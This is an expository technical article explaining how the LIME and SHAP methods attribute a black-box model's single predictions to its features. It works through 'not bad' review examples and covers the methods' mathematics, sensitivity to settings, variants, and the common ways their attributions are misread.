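# LIME and SHAP: what local explanations of black-box models reveal and where they mislead

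## What it means to explain one prediction of a black-box model

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to data. Its inputs are features, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review, or a patch of an X-ray. Its output is often a probability, such as the probability that the applicant will repay or that the review is positive. If a model has few features and combines them simply, a person can read it and see why it gave the output it did. A person cannot do this with a random forest of a thousand decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights, and has to treat it as a black box. People can observe a black box's output for a given input, but they do not understand, or do not use, what happens in between.

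A model can be a black box because it is too complex to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. Its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if it were published, but the owner keeps it private, so judges and defendants can't inspect it.

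LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are the best-known methods for explaining such models from the outside. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, and Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee followed with SHAP a year later. Both methods produce post-hoc explanations, which describe the behaviour of a model that has already been trained. They only need to query the model, feeding it perturbations (altered copies of the input) and recording how the output changes. The result is a list of attributions, one signed number per feature, positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed it down. LIME gets these numbers by fitting a simple model around the prediction, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features.

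Such a list is a local explanation. It concerns one prediction, whereas a global explanation concerns the model as a whole, and the two can differ a good deal. Income may matter most to a lending model on average but hardly count for an applicant with a decent salary and three missed payments. Local explanations are attractive because a description short enough to read may fit a complicated model near one input when no short description would fit it everywhere. The drawback is that nobody knows quite how far from that input the description still holds. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which LIME's creators published within a year of introducing the method, examines a LIME explanation of why a model put one person's salary below $50,000 and points out that a reader could not tell which other people the explanation applied to.

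### What people want explanations for

Ribeiro and colleagues originally presented LIME as a way to help people decide what to trust, and they distinguished trusting a single prediction from trusting a model. Their example of the first is a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. The doctor can then use their own knowledge of flu to accept or overrule the prediction.

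A hospital deciding whether to install the software has to trust the whole model, which is harder than trusting one prediction. The usual evidence is accuracy on data held back from training, but those data often share the training data's flaws. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the label. A model can score well by using the ID and then fail on new patients. This problem is very hard to notice from the raw data and predictions alone, but obvious when "patient ID" appears near the top of an explanation. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, is called a shortcut, and finding shortcuts is a large part of debugging a model. In all these uses, the explanation helps only if the reader knows enough about the subject, such as medicine or lending, to see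 that a feature is out of place.

People affected by a decision also have a claim to reasons, sometimes a legal one. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give anyone they refuse a list of "principal reasons". Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act grants a right to explanation in high-risk domains. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes how companies typically meet the US requirement by scoring features with SHAP or LIME and listing the highest-scoring ones in a letter. The letter is supposed to help applicants spot discrimination, correct false information and learn how to get approved next time, but a single list of features has to serve all three purposes and serves the last one badly.

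### Three things an attribution is not

An attribution measures how much a feature's value contributed to a model's output. People readily mistake it for the feature's effect in the real world. Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues warn against this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation. They simulated the customers of a subscription business, so they knew every feature's true effect, and trained a model to predict who would renew. According to the SHAP values, reporting more bugs raised the predicted chance of renewal and a bigger discount lowered it. In the simulation, reporting bugs had no effect on renewal and discounts slightly increased it.

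SHAP had described the model correctly. Customers who need the product use it heavily, report more bugs and renew, while sales staff give discounts to customers they expect to lose. The model had picked up both correlations and used them, which is fine for forecasting revenue. But the same chart can mislead someone who uses it to decide what to do. A proposal to add bugs would be easy to reject, but the chart also gave advertising spend a positive attribution, which looks plausible even though the true effect was zero. A feature with low SHAP importance can also change the outcome a great deal if someone manipulates it, as in one of the constructed cases in *FADO* (2026), a paper on estimating the effects of interventions.

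The best-known real case comes from a 1990s project that trained several kinds of model to predict deaths from pneumonia. One of them, a rule learner, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A negative attribution for asthma would have described such a model correctly, but anyone who took it for a medical fact and sent asthmatic patients home would have put them in danger.

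Attributions are a poor guide even for a refused applicant who only wants to know what would change the model's output, not how the world works. Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the four top-scoring features for each refused applicant. They then enumerated the changes open to that person to see whether altering any one listed feature could turn the refusal into an approval. For a logistic regression trained on a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists contained no such feature.

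Part of that failure comes from the situation rather than the methods. No change would have helped 22.2% of the refused applicants, and another 36.8% would have had to change two or more features together, so a perfect list could have helped only 41.0%. SHAP's lists named a useful feature for 22.7% and LIME's for 7.3%. Some of the features they named, such as age, can't be changed, but leaving those out raised SHAP's figure only to 29.7%. An attribution measures how much a feature's present value contributed to the prediction, while advice depends on what the model would predict at other values. Those predictions can be odd. In another of the datasets, one applicant who was using 99% of the available credit would have been approved after cutting this to 66%, but not after cutting it to 55%.

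Attributions also don't show how a model computes its output. One program can double a number by multiplying it by two and another by adding it to itself. Their outputs match for every input, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list implementation invariance as a formal property of attribution methods, meaning that models that compute the same function get the same attributions. Large attributions for postcode and income in a loan refusal therefore don't show whether the network combines the two into something like an estimate of wealth or handles them separately. Mechanistic interpretability addresses such questions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as a field that manipulates a model's internals directly to establish how it computes. The difference may not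 matter much to a lender or a doctor, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model would reach the same answer in the same way on an unfamiliar input.

### Explaining a black box or doing without one

Rudin thinks that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can read instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any real explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% to distrust. She also denies that readable models are less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful features. Her main example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, which an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS,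 which uses more than 130 factors.

The pneumonia data support the same conclusion. Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each part as a graph. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees. The model also learned the asthma pattern, but the pattern was visible in the graph of the asthma term and could be corrected by deleting or redrawing that term.

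Defenders of post-hoc explanation mostly grant Rudin's premise. The LIME paper says that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so LIME aims for faithfulness near one input. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) adds that human experts' accounts of their own judgments often fail to match how they reached them, and that people rely on these accounts anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues make the more practical argument that a model compact enough to read usually predicts less accurately on text and images, where the space of possible inputs is enormous. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says the same of many real problems, and cites the view that doctors owe their patients whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

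Models described as "readable" can still be hard to interpret. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that additive models of the kind Caruana used often produce curves too jagged for a practitioner to understand. Still, Rudin's argument is strongest for tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, and credit scoring, where lenders rely on SHAP and LIME, mostly uses such tables. The argument is much weaker for classifiers of photographs or free text.

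### Two words and four predictions

A two-word example shows why attribution is difficult. Suppose a classifier reads the review "not bad" and returns the probability that it is positive. Querying the classifier with each word present or deleted gives four outputs.

| Words in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.9 |

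How much each word contributed to the 0.9 depends on which other words are already present. Adding "bad" to an empty review moves the output from 0.5 to 0.1, an effect of minus 0.4, while adding it to "not" moves the output from 0.4 to 0.9, an effect of plus 0.5. Both figures are correct, despite their opposite signs. Similarly, "not" has an effect of minus 0.1 on its own and plus 0.8 next to "bad".

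The effects of the individual words also don't add up to the effect of the phrase. The whole phrase raised the output by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. The effects of the two words taken alone add up to minus 0.5, which would put the review at a probability of zero. Deleting each word in turn from the full phrase lowers the output by 0.8 for "not" and 0.5 for "bad". These add up to 1.3, more than three times the actual increase. Each word's effect depends on the other word, so measuring them one at a time either misses their interaction or counts it twice.

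So a single number for "bad" has to be minus 0.4, plus 0.5, or some blend of the two, and none of these shows that the effect changes sign depending on the word before it. The table leaves nothing out, but its length doubles with each added word. A ten-word review has 1,024 rows, and a twenty-word review has more than a million. Nobody can read a table that long, so people accept one number per word, and it matters which rule produces that number.

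## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME uses regression to fit a weighted sum of the features, called the surrogate, to the black box's outputs on many perturbed copies of one input. Copies closer to the original input count more in the fit. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions, one per feature, and they are only as good as the surrogate's approximation of the black box near that input.

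### The algorithm

The features a model takes in are often meaningless to a reader. A text classifier may work on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent words, and an image classifier on three colour values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore gave LIME a second, readable version of the input, with one on/off switch for each word of the text or patch of the image. Every switch is on for the original input, and turning some off produces a perturbation, such as a review with three words missing. The algorithm then has five steps.

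1. Turn off a random set of switches, and repeat this several thousand times. The size of the set is also random, so some copies are almost intact and others almost empty.
2. Rebuild each copy in the form the black box expects, and record the output, for example the probability that the review is positive.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ is a width that the user can set.
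4. Use Lasso, a form of regression that discards weak features, to select K features that predict the recorded outputs well.
5. Fit a weighted sum of those K features by weighted least squares, and report its coefficients.

A copy identical to the original has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ and to 0.02 at 2σ, so the width σ determines how close a copy must be to the original to have much influence on the fit.

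In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here f is the black box, z is an altered copy of the input x, z′ is that copy's row of switches written as ones and zeros, and π is the weight from step 3. The sum adds up the squared gaps between black box and surrogate, each weighted by π, so a large miss counts much more than a small one, and a miss close to x counts more than the same miss far away. Ω penalizes complexity. In the original paper it is a hard limit, set to zero for a surrogate with at most K features and infinity for any other.

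Testing every possible set of K features would take far too long, so LIME uses lasso to approximate the best set. Lasso penalizes the total size of the coefficients, and a large enough penalty forces most of them to exactly zero. LIME lowers the penalty until K features have non-zero coefficients. Because the penalty also shrinks those coefficients, LIME keeps only the selected features and recalculates their coefficients in step 5.

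The running time depends on the number of queries and the speed of the black box. On a laptop in 2016, an explanation with 5,000 copies took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees. An explanation took about ten minutes for Inception, an image network from Google.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits of LIME. First, the switches may not be able to express what the model responds to. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", greying out one patch leaves the tint everywhere else, so no patch looks important. Second, the black box may be so nonlinear near the input that no weighted sum fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user the error left over after the fit, which gives some warning of this second problem.

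### Switches for words, patches and columns

For text, turning a switch off deletes every occurrence of a word. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) reports that LIME's public package makes 5,000 altered copies of a document by default. For each copy, it draws a number between 1 and d, the number of distinct words in the document, and deletes that many of them at random. It measures distance by comparing the rows of switches, so a copy's weight depends only on how many distinct words are missing. A copy without "the" is therefore as close to the original as a copy without "not", even if the second means the opposite. Because LIME only deletes words, it can't attribute anything to a word that isn't in the document.

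For images, a segmentation algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into patches, and LIME turns a patch off by painting it grey. Ribeiro and colleagues applied this to a photograph to which Inception assigned a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar", the correct answer. The patches that counted towards "electric guitar" lay on the fretboard, which made the mistake look reasonable. Other users paint the patch black or blur it, and this choice can change the explanation.

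Tables are harder to handle because an applicant's income has no obvious "off" value. The package divides each numeric column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. The switch for income is on when a copy's income falls in the same bin as the applicant's. To make a copy, the package picks one of the four bins at random for every column, then draws a value within it from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The attribution therefore applies to a range, such as "income is between 30,000 and 45,000", not to the applicant's exact income.

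### "Not bad" with four queries

The two-word review "not bad" has only four versions, so LIME could query the model on all of them and would need neither sampling nor Lasso. If the weights are 1 for the full phrase, 0.5 for each word alone and 0.1 for the empty review, the best-fitting surrogate has an intercept of −0.10 and adds 0.62 if "not" is present and 0.32 if "bad" is present.

| Words in the review | Weight | Black box | Surrogate |
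|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| "bad" | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| neither word | 0.1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The surrogate is within 0.06 of the model's output for the full phrase. For the empty review it is off by 0.60 and predicts an impossible negative probability, but an error there gets only a tenth of the weight. Some error is unavoidable because the surrogate has only three adjustable numbers to match four outputs, and it cannot represent how the effect of "bad" depends on "not". The weights determine how the error is distributed across the four outputs, and changing them also changes the attributions.

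| Weights: both words, one word, neither | "not" | "bad" | Surrogate's value for "not bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +0.35 | +0.05 | 0.68 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.1 | +0.62 | +0.32 | 0.84 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.0003 | +0.80 | +0.50 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, each attribution is the average of the word's two effects. "Bad" lowered the probability by 0.4 on its own and raised it by 0.5 after "not", so its effects nearly cancel. The last row uses the weights that the package's default width for text would assign to these four versions. The empty review then hardly counts, so the surrogate matches the other three outputs almost exactly, and each attribution is the drop in probability from deleting that word from the full phrase.

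The attribution for "bad" is ten times as large in the last row as in the first, although the black box is the same and all three fits are correct. This is why Sarpong and Commey treat the choice of neighbourhood as one of the assumptions that define an attribution and should be reported with it. A reader who sees +0.05 or +0.50 without the weights can't know what the number measures.

### What the coefficients are, mathematically

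Several theorists have worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of copies grows. They mostly study black boxes simple enough that the right answer is known, reasoning that a method that fails on these can't be trusted with a neural network.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, began with linear models and a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data. Their main result is that each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature, and features the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. This fits the original LIME paper's finding that LIME recovered over 90% of the features that two kinds of interpretable model used.

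But the factor of proportionality differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on a ten-input model that computes 10 times the first input minus 10 times the second and ignores the rest. The first two inputs matter equally, yet at a width of 1 LIME gave them coefficients of about +11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the width to 0.53, the second input disappeared from the explanation. Because LIME bins the inputs, its coefficient for each input of a linear model is the model's coefficient times the difference between two weighted averages of that input, one over copies inside the input's bin and one over copies outside it. At a width of 0.53, the two averages for the second input were equal, so its coefficient was zero.

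Garreau and von Luxburg then analysed the package's default settings in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) and proved that the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls in. So if two applicants fall in the same bin for every column, they get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the black box gives them different scores. Nearly identical applicants on either side of a bin boundary can get very different explanations.

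The number of bins can strongly affect the explanation. If a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have their middles at −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. For a linear model, the default version of LIME multiplies the model's coefficient by the gap between the middle of the input's bin and the average of the other three middles. This gap is about +3.3 for an input of 1 or 4.9, and about −3.3 for an input of −1. With five bins, an input of 1 falls in the central bin, the gap is zero, and the column disappears from the explanation however heavily the model relies on it. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on a linear model with ten such columns, and moving from four bins to five brought all ten of LIME's coefficients close to zero.

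The default neighbourhood for tables is also much wider than the word "local" suggests. Its width grows with the square root of the number of columns, and a copy that leaves the applicant's bin in every column still has about half the weight of one that leaves it in none. As the weights approach equality, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the income attribution reduces to the average output over copies in the applicant's income bin, minus the average over copies in the other bins. In both groups, the other columns range over everything in the training data. This difference is worth knowing, but it is closer to a comparison across the whole dataset than to an account of how the model behaves around one applicant.

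For nonlinear black boxes, the width can change an attribution's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this with a smooth regression model trained on wine data. Mardaoui and Garreau saw it in text, where the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. But they found that LIME did well on simple text models. For a small decision tree based on the words "food", "about" and "everything", LIME gave these words large coefficients and all others coefficients near zero.

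### Why a narrower neighbourhood can make things worse

Narrowing a neighbourhood that is too wide can help, since a complicated function is usually closer to linear over a small region, but a neighbourhood can also be too narrow to be informative. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, tried different widths on a random forest that classifies wines, with binning turned off. Reducing the width from 100 to 0.75 changed the ranking of the features. At 0.1 every coefficient was zero, because nearly all the weight was on the original input, and a single point contains no information about how the prediction changes when a feature changes.

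Many different surrogates would fit one point alone, so the zeros need a further explanation. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, trace them to the package's final fit, which uses ridge regression and so adds a small penalty on the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty is negligible when there are thousands of copies with substantial weights. When the weights are tiny, fitting the copies barely reduces the weighted error, so the penalty pushes every coefficient close to zero.

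The same effect occurs with the review "not bad". Without a ridge penalty, narrowing the neighbourhood moves the attributions towards +0.80 and +0.50. But if each single-word version has a weight of 0.001 and the penalty is 1, the package's default, both attributions fall below 0.001. The penalty explains this drop better than the narrow width does. Garreau and von Luxburg state that coefficients vanish at very small widths even without a penalty, but this is hard to reconcile with their own formula for linear models, which doesn't contain the width.

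Tan and colleagues calculated how extreme the weights can get for an image of 20 patches at a width of 0.25, with distance based on the number of missing patches. A copy that lacks one patch has a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a copy that lacks half of them, which is typical when a coin toss decides each patch, has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two copies in 100,000 lack at most one patch. Nearly all of LIME's queries are therefore for copies that have almost no effect on the fit, and its results also vary a good deal between runs.

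Nobody has found a general rule for setting the width. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large values, which avoid the region where coefficients vanish or change sign but give up much of the locality that LIME is meant to provide. Gaudel and colleagues suggest choosing the width at which the surrogate fits best. For a deep network that classifies the brightness curves of stars, the best width differed by a factor of 200 among three inputs. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the choice as a significant problem, especially with many features. A sensible precaution is to compute the explanation at several widths and distrust any attribution whose sign changes.

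### Submodular pick: which predictions to inspect

Someone deciding whether to trust a whole model can read only a few explanations, and a few chosen at random may all show the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added submodular pick, a procedure that selects a small, varied set of predictions to explain.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every input in a dataset. A feature's importance is the square root of the sum of the absolute values of its attributions across all inputs. The score of a set of inputs is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations, counting each feature once. Finding the best set takes too long on a large dataset, so the procedure starts with the highest-scoring input and keeps adding whichever input raises the score most. This shortcut always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

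Suppose a user has time for two out of four reviews. "Plot" and "acting" explain the predictions for the first two, "plot" alone explains the third, and "packaging" explains the fourth, all with attributions of size 1. The importances are then 1.73 for "plot", 1.41 for "acting" and 1 for "packaging". The procedure first picks one of the first two reviews, whose words have a total importance of 3.14. The other one and the third would add no new words, so it picks the fourth next, and the user learns that the model also uses "packaging".

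Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure with simulated users before they turned to real people and newsgroup posts. They added ten artificial features that predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests that looked equally accurate before testing but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user distrusted any prediction that depended on an artificial feature seen in the explanations, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more often than any other combination of explanation and selection methods. Its lead over LIME with randomly chosen inputs was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulated user was unrealistically good, though, because it recognised every artificial feature it saw.

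The scoring favours features that matter in many predictions, so a shortcut that affects only a few inputs may never appear in the chosen explanations. The procedure also has to explain every input before it can choose any. At ten minutes per image, 1,000 images would take about a week. The top-left patch of one photograph has nothing to do with the top-left patch of another, so for images the columns of the table would first need a description that applies across photographs, such as colour. Ribeiro and colleagues left that to later work.

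### Variants and what they repair

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 48 variants of LIME and sorts them by the problem each one addresses: neighbourhoods that don't match the input, surrogates that fit badly, explanations that are hard to read, results that vary, and slow computation.

| Problem | Variant | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The width is arbitrary | OptiLIME | Searches for a width that balances good fit against stable results |
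| Copies look unlike real data | MeLIME | Generates copies with a model of the data |
| A weighted sum fits badly | QLIME | Fits a quadratic curve |
| A weighted sum fits badly | LIMEtree | Fits regression trees |
| Results vary between runs | DLIME | Replaces random copies with similar training examples |
| Results vary between runs | BayLIME | Uses Bayesian regression, which can include prior knowledge |
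| Patches cut across objects | DSEG-LIME | Uses a modern segmentation model to find meaningful regions |
| Too many queries for text | Attention-LIME | Uses the model's attention weights to narrow the search |
| One number per word hides combinations | Anchors | Gives if-then rules, such as "not bad" implies positive |

Anchors, a rule-based method by LIME's creators, suits the two-word review best because a rule can include both words together, while a weighted sum has to split their joint effect between them. However, a rule doesn't show how much each word contributed.

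Two of the repairs deal directly with the collapse at small widths. Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling, so that GLIME mostly draws copies that are already close to the input and counts them equally. One version of GLIME converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer queries. Gaudel and colleagues replace the on/off switches with dimmers: a patch can be 5% darker instead of gone, which allows copies as close to the original as the user likes. (Their s-LIME is a different method from another variant called S-LIME, which estimates how many copies a stable result needs.)

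On a small neural network trained on the COMPAS data, the s-LIME surrogate reproduced 79% of the variation in the black box's outputs, against 31% for LIME, with each method at its best width. Part of this gain is automatic, because each method is judged on its own neighbourhood and any smooth function is nearly linear in a small enough one. Stronger evidence comes from a logistic regression on the same data, where Gaudel and colleagues knew the important features and s-LIME found all of them, while LIME found about half. But s-LIME doesn't work for text, because a word is either present or absent and can't be changed by a small amount. It is also of little use for decision trees and random forests, whose output is flat almost everywhere and changes in steps, so no feature has any effect within a small enough neighbourhood.

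Newer variants mostly change the copies or the surrogate. *LIME-LLM* (2026) replaces broken text with fluent rewrites and measures closeness by meaning as well as shared words, so a copy that reverses a sentence's meaning need not count as close. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local models from adversarial pairs, made with small input changes that alter the prediction. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) fits a curved surrogate and, at LIME's default width, reports smaller errors than LIME on every dataset and classifier it covers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also drops the weighted sum, arguing that a surrogate needs enough capacity to follow the black box. More capacity reduces the error but gives the reader more to interpret, and Gaudel and colleagues doubt that people can easily read even a quadratic surrogate.

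It is hard to say which of these variants is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of them, and many of the papers compare their method only with the original LIME. Papers that include other variants usually choose S-LIME or BayLIME, because their code is available. A practitioner can pick a variant that targets a known problem, such as unstable results or badly cut patches, but the published comparisons rarely show whether it beats others that target the same problem.

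## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the features

LIME's attributions depend on how much weight each altered copy gets, and the method doesn't determine what those weights should be. SHAP starts from a rule from game theory for dividing a total. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn a payoff together should divide it when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. The owner knows the profit for every possible group of employees and wants to work out how much of the full staff's profit is due to each employee.

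Shapley's answer is a weighted average of the amounts a player adds to every possible group of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all M players, S is a group that doesn't include player i, and v(S) is the payoff that S earns alone. To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as players. The payoff v(S) becomes the model's output when only the features in S are known, and v is called the value function.

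The weights are easier to understand if we imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order. The fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i. With four players, it is 1/4 for the empty group, 1/12 for each of the three groups of one, 1/12 for each of the three pairs, and 1/4 for the group of all three others. Each group size therefore has the same total weight, and the Shapley value is the player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

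The words in the review "not bad" can be added in only two orders. The classifier returned 0.5 for an empty review, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.9 for the whole phrase.

| Order | Effect of "not" | Effect of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" arrives first | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5 |
| "bad" arrives first | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | +0.35 | +0.05 |

The attributions add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.9 and 0.5. This always happens because the steps lead from the empty review to the full one in any order, so every row has the same total. But the +0.05 for "bad" is easy to misread because it comes from two large effects that nearly cancel.

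*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines SHAP's value function, v(S), as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. When no feature is known, v(S) is the average prediction, so SHAP values explain why one prediction differs from the average. Most models can't run with missing inputs, so the software fills in the absent features from background data, and different ways of filling them in can give different attributions.

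### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee considered all explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each feature present. LIME's surrogate and several methods for neural networks have this form. Lundberg and Lee then required the explanations to satisfy three properties.

- **Local accuracy**, also called completeness: the constant and the attributions add up to the model's output for the input.
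- **Missingness**: a feature that is absent from the input gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency**: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features, its attribution must not fall.

An older heuristic for decision trees violates consistency. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Lundberg, Erion and colleagues altered a tree so that one feature clearly mattered more, and the heuristic gave that feature a smaller attribution than before.

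The SHAP paper's theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties is slightly wrong as stated. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a counterexample using a rule that removes the features in one fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. If a model outputs 3 with two features present, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, removing the first feature lowers the output by 2 and removing the second lowers it by 1. The rule has all three properties, yet it gives different attributions to two interchangeable features, while Shapley values would give each 1.5. The theorem holds once it also requires symmetry, meaning equal attributions for features that contribute equally to every group. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, had listed symmetry as an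 assumption, but a year later they argued that it followed from the others. Adding it back makes little practical difference, since hardly anyone would want a method without symmetry.

The corrected theorem shows that Shapley values are the only choice once the value function is fixed. It doesn't determine which value function to use, and Sarpong and Commey consider this often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Chen and colleagues point out that every version of SHAP satisfies the properties relative to its own value function. Two versions can therefore give the same applicant different attributions even though the theorem applies to both.

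The theorem also does not prove that these properties are what a user needs. Consistency compares two models, but a refused applicant was assessed with only one. Completeness requires the method to divide every joint effect among individual features, even when the useful fact is that two features work together.

Lundberg and Lee collected some evidence that people find the split natural. They described a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had either fever or cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise, and asked 30 people to divide a score of 2 between the symptoms. In a second task, 52 people divided $5 among three men, who had earned it because the best of them answered five questions correctly. The other two had answered four and none. Shapley values give each symptom 1 and the men $3, $2 and $0. The participants' answers were much closer to SHAP's than to those of the other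 methods tested. But the participants knew the whole rule and were judging a fair division. Someone who sees only "fever: +1" for a black box would be unlikely to guess that this patient's score would rise from 2 to 5 without the fever.

### Kernel SHAP: LIME with a different weighting

LIME and Shapley values look unrelated, since one comes from a regression and the other from an average over orders. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it drops the penalty on complexity and gives an altered copy with s of its M features present the weight

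$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

This weighting is the Shapley kernel, and the method that uses it is Kernel SHAP. With four features, the weight is 0.25 for a copy with one feature present, 0.125 for a copy with two and 0.25 for a copy with three. The formula divides by zero for the copies with no features or all four, which amounts to an infinite weight. In practice, the software makes the surrogate match the model exactly on those two copies, which guarantees that the attributions have the right total.

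LIME's weights fall steadily as features disappear, but the Shapley kernel is symmetric. A copy that has lost all but one feature gets the same weight as a copy that has lost only one, and copies missing about half their features get the least. With 15 features, a copy with one feature present has about 1,700 times the weight of a copy with seven. Kernel SHAP is thus local because it explains one prediction, but it doesn't concentrate on inputs close to the original.

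The fit returns Shapley values because the kernel's weights turn into Shapley's own weights when one solves the regression. With the two end points fixed, the solution for feature i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{M} + \frac{1}{M-1}\Bigl[\sum_{S \ni i}(M-|S|)\,\pi(|S|)\,v(S) - \sum_{S \not\ni i}|S|\,\pi(|S|)\,v(S)\Bigr]$$

where both sums leave out the empty and the full set. With four features, a pair that includes feature i enters the first sum with weight 2 × 0.125 / 3, or 1/12. Shapley's formula also gives this pair a weight of 1/12, as the result of adding i to a group of one. The other sizes match in the same way. For "not bad", the solution is 0.4/2 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.35 for "not", as before. LIME with equal weights gave the same two attributions, but its surrogate missed the model's output for the full phrase. With three or more features, equal weights no longer give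 Shapley values in general.

Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by regression on a sample of feature combinations, so it doesn't have to query them all. Lundberg and Lee tested it on two decision trees, one that used ten features and one that used three of 100. Kernel SHAP came close to the true values with fewer queries than a method that samples orderings of the features. LIME's attributions could be quite different from the true values, and in the 2016 version of the experiment some of those for the ten-feature tree even had the opposite sign. Lundberg and Lee treat this as a fault in LIME's weights, which they call heuristic, but it is a fault only if the goal is to estimate Shapley values. LIME was designed to describe the model near the input.

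### Linear models and the constant term

For a linear model, SHAP needs no sampling. If the features are independent, the attribution of feature i is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

where w is the model's coefficient and E[x] the feature's average. Learning the feature's value replaces the average with the actual value, and in a linear model this changes the output by the same amount whatever else is known. Every order gives the same contribution, so there is nothing to average.

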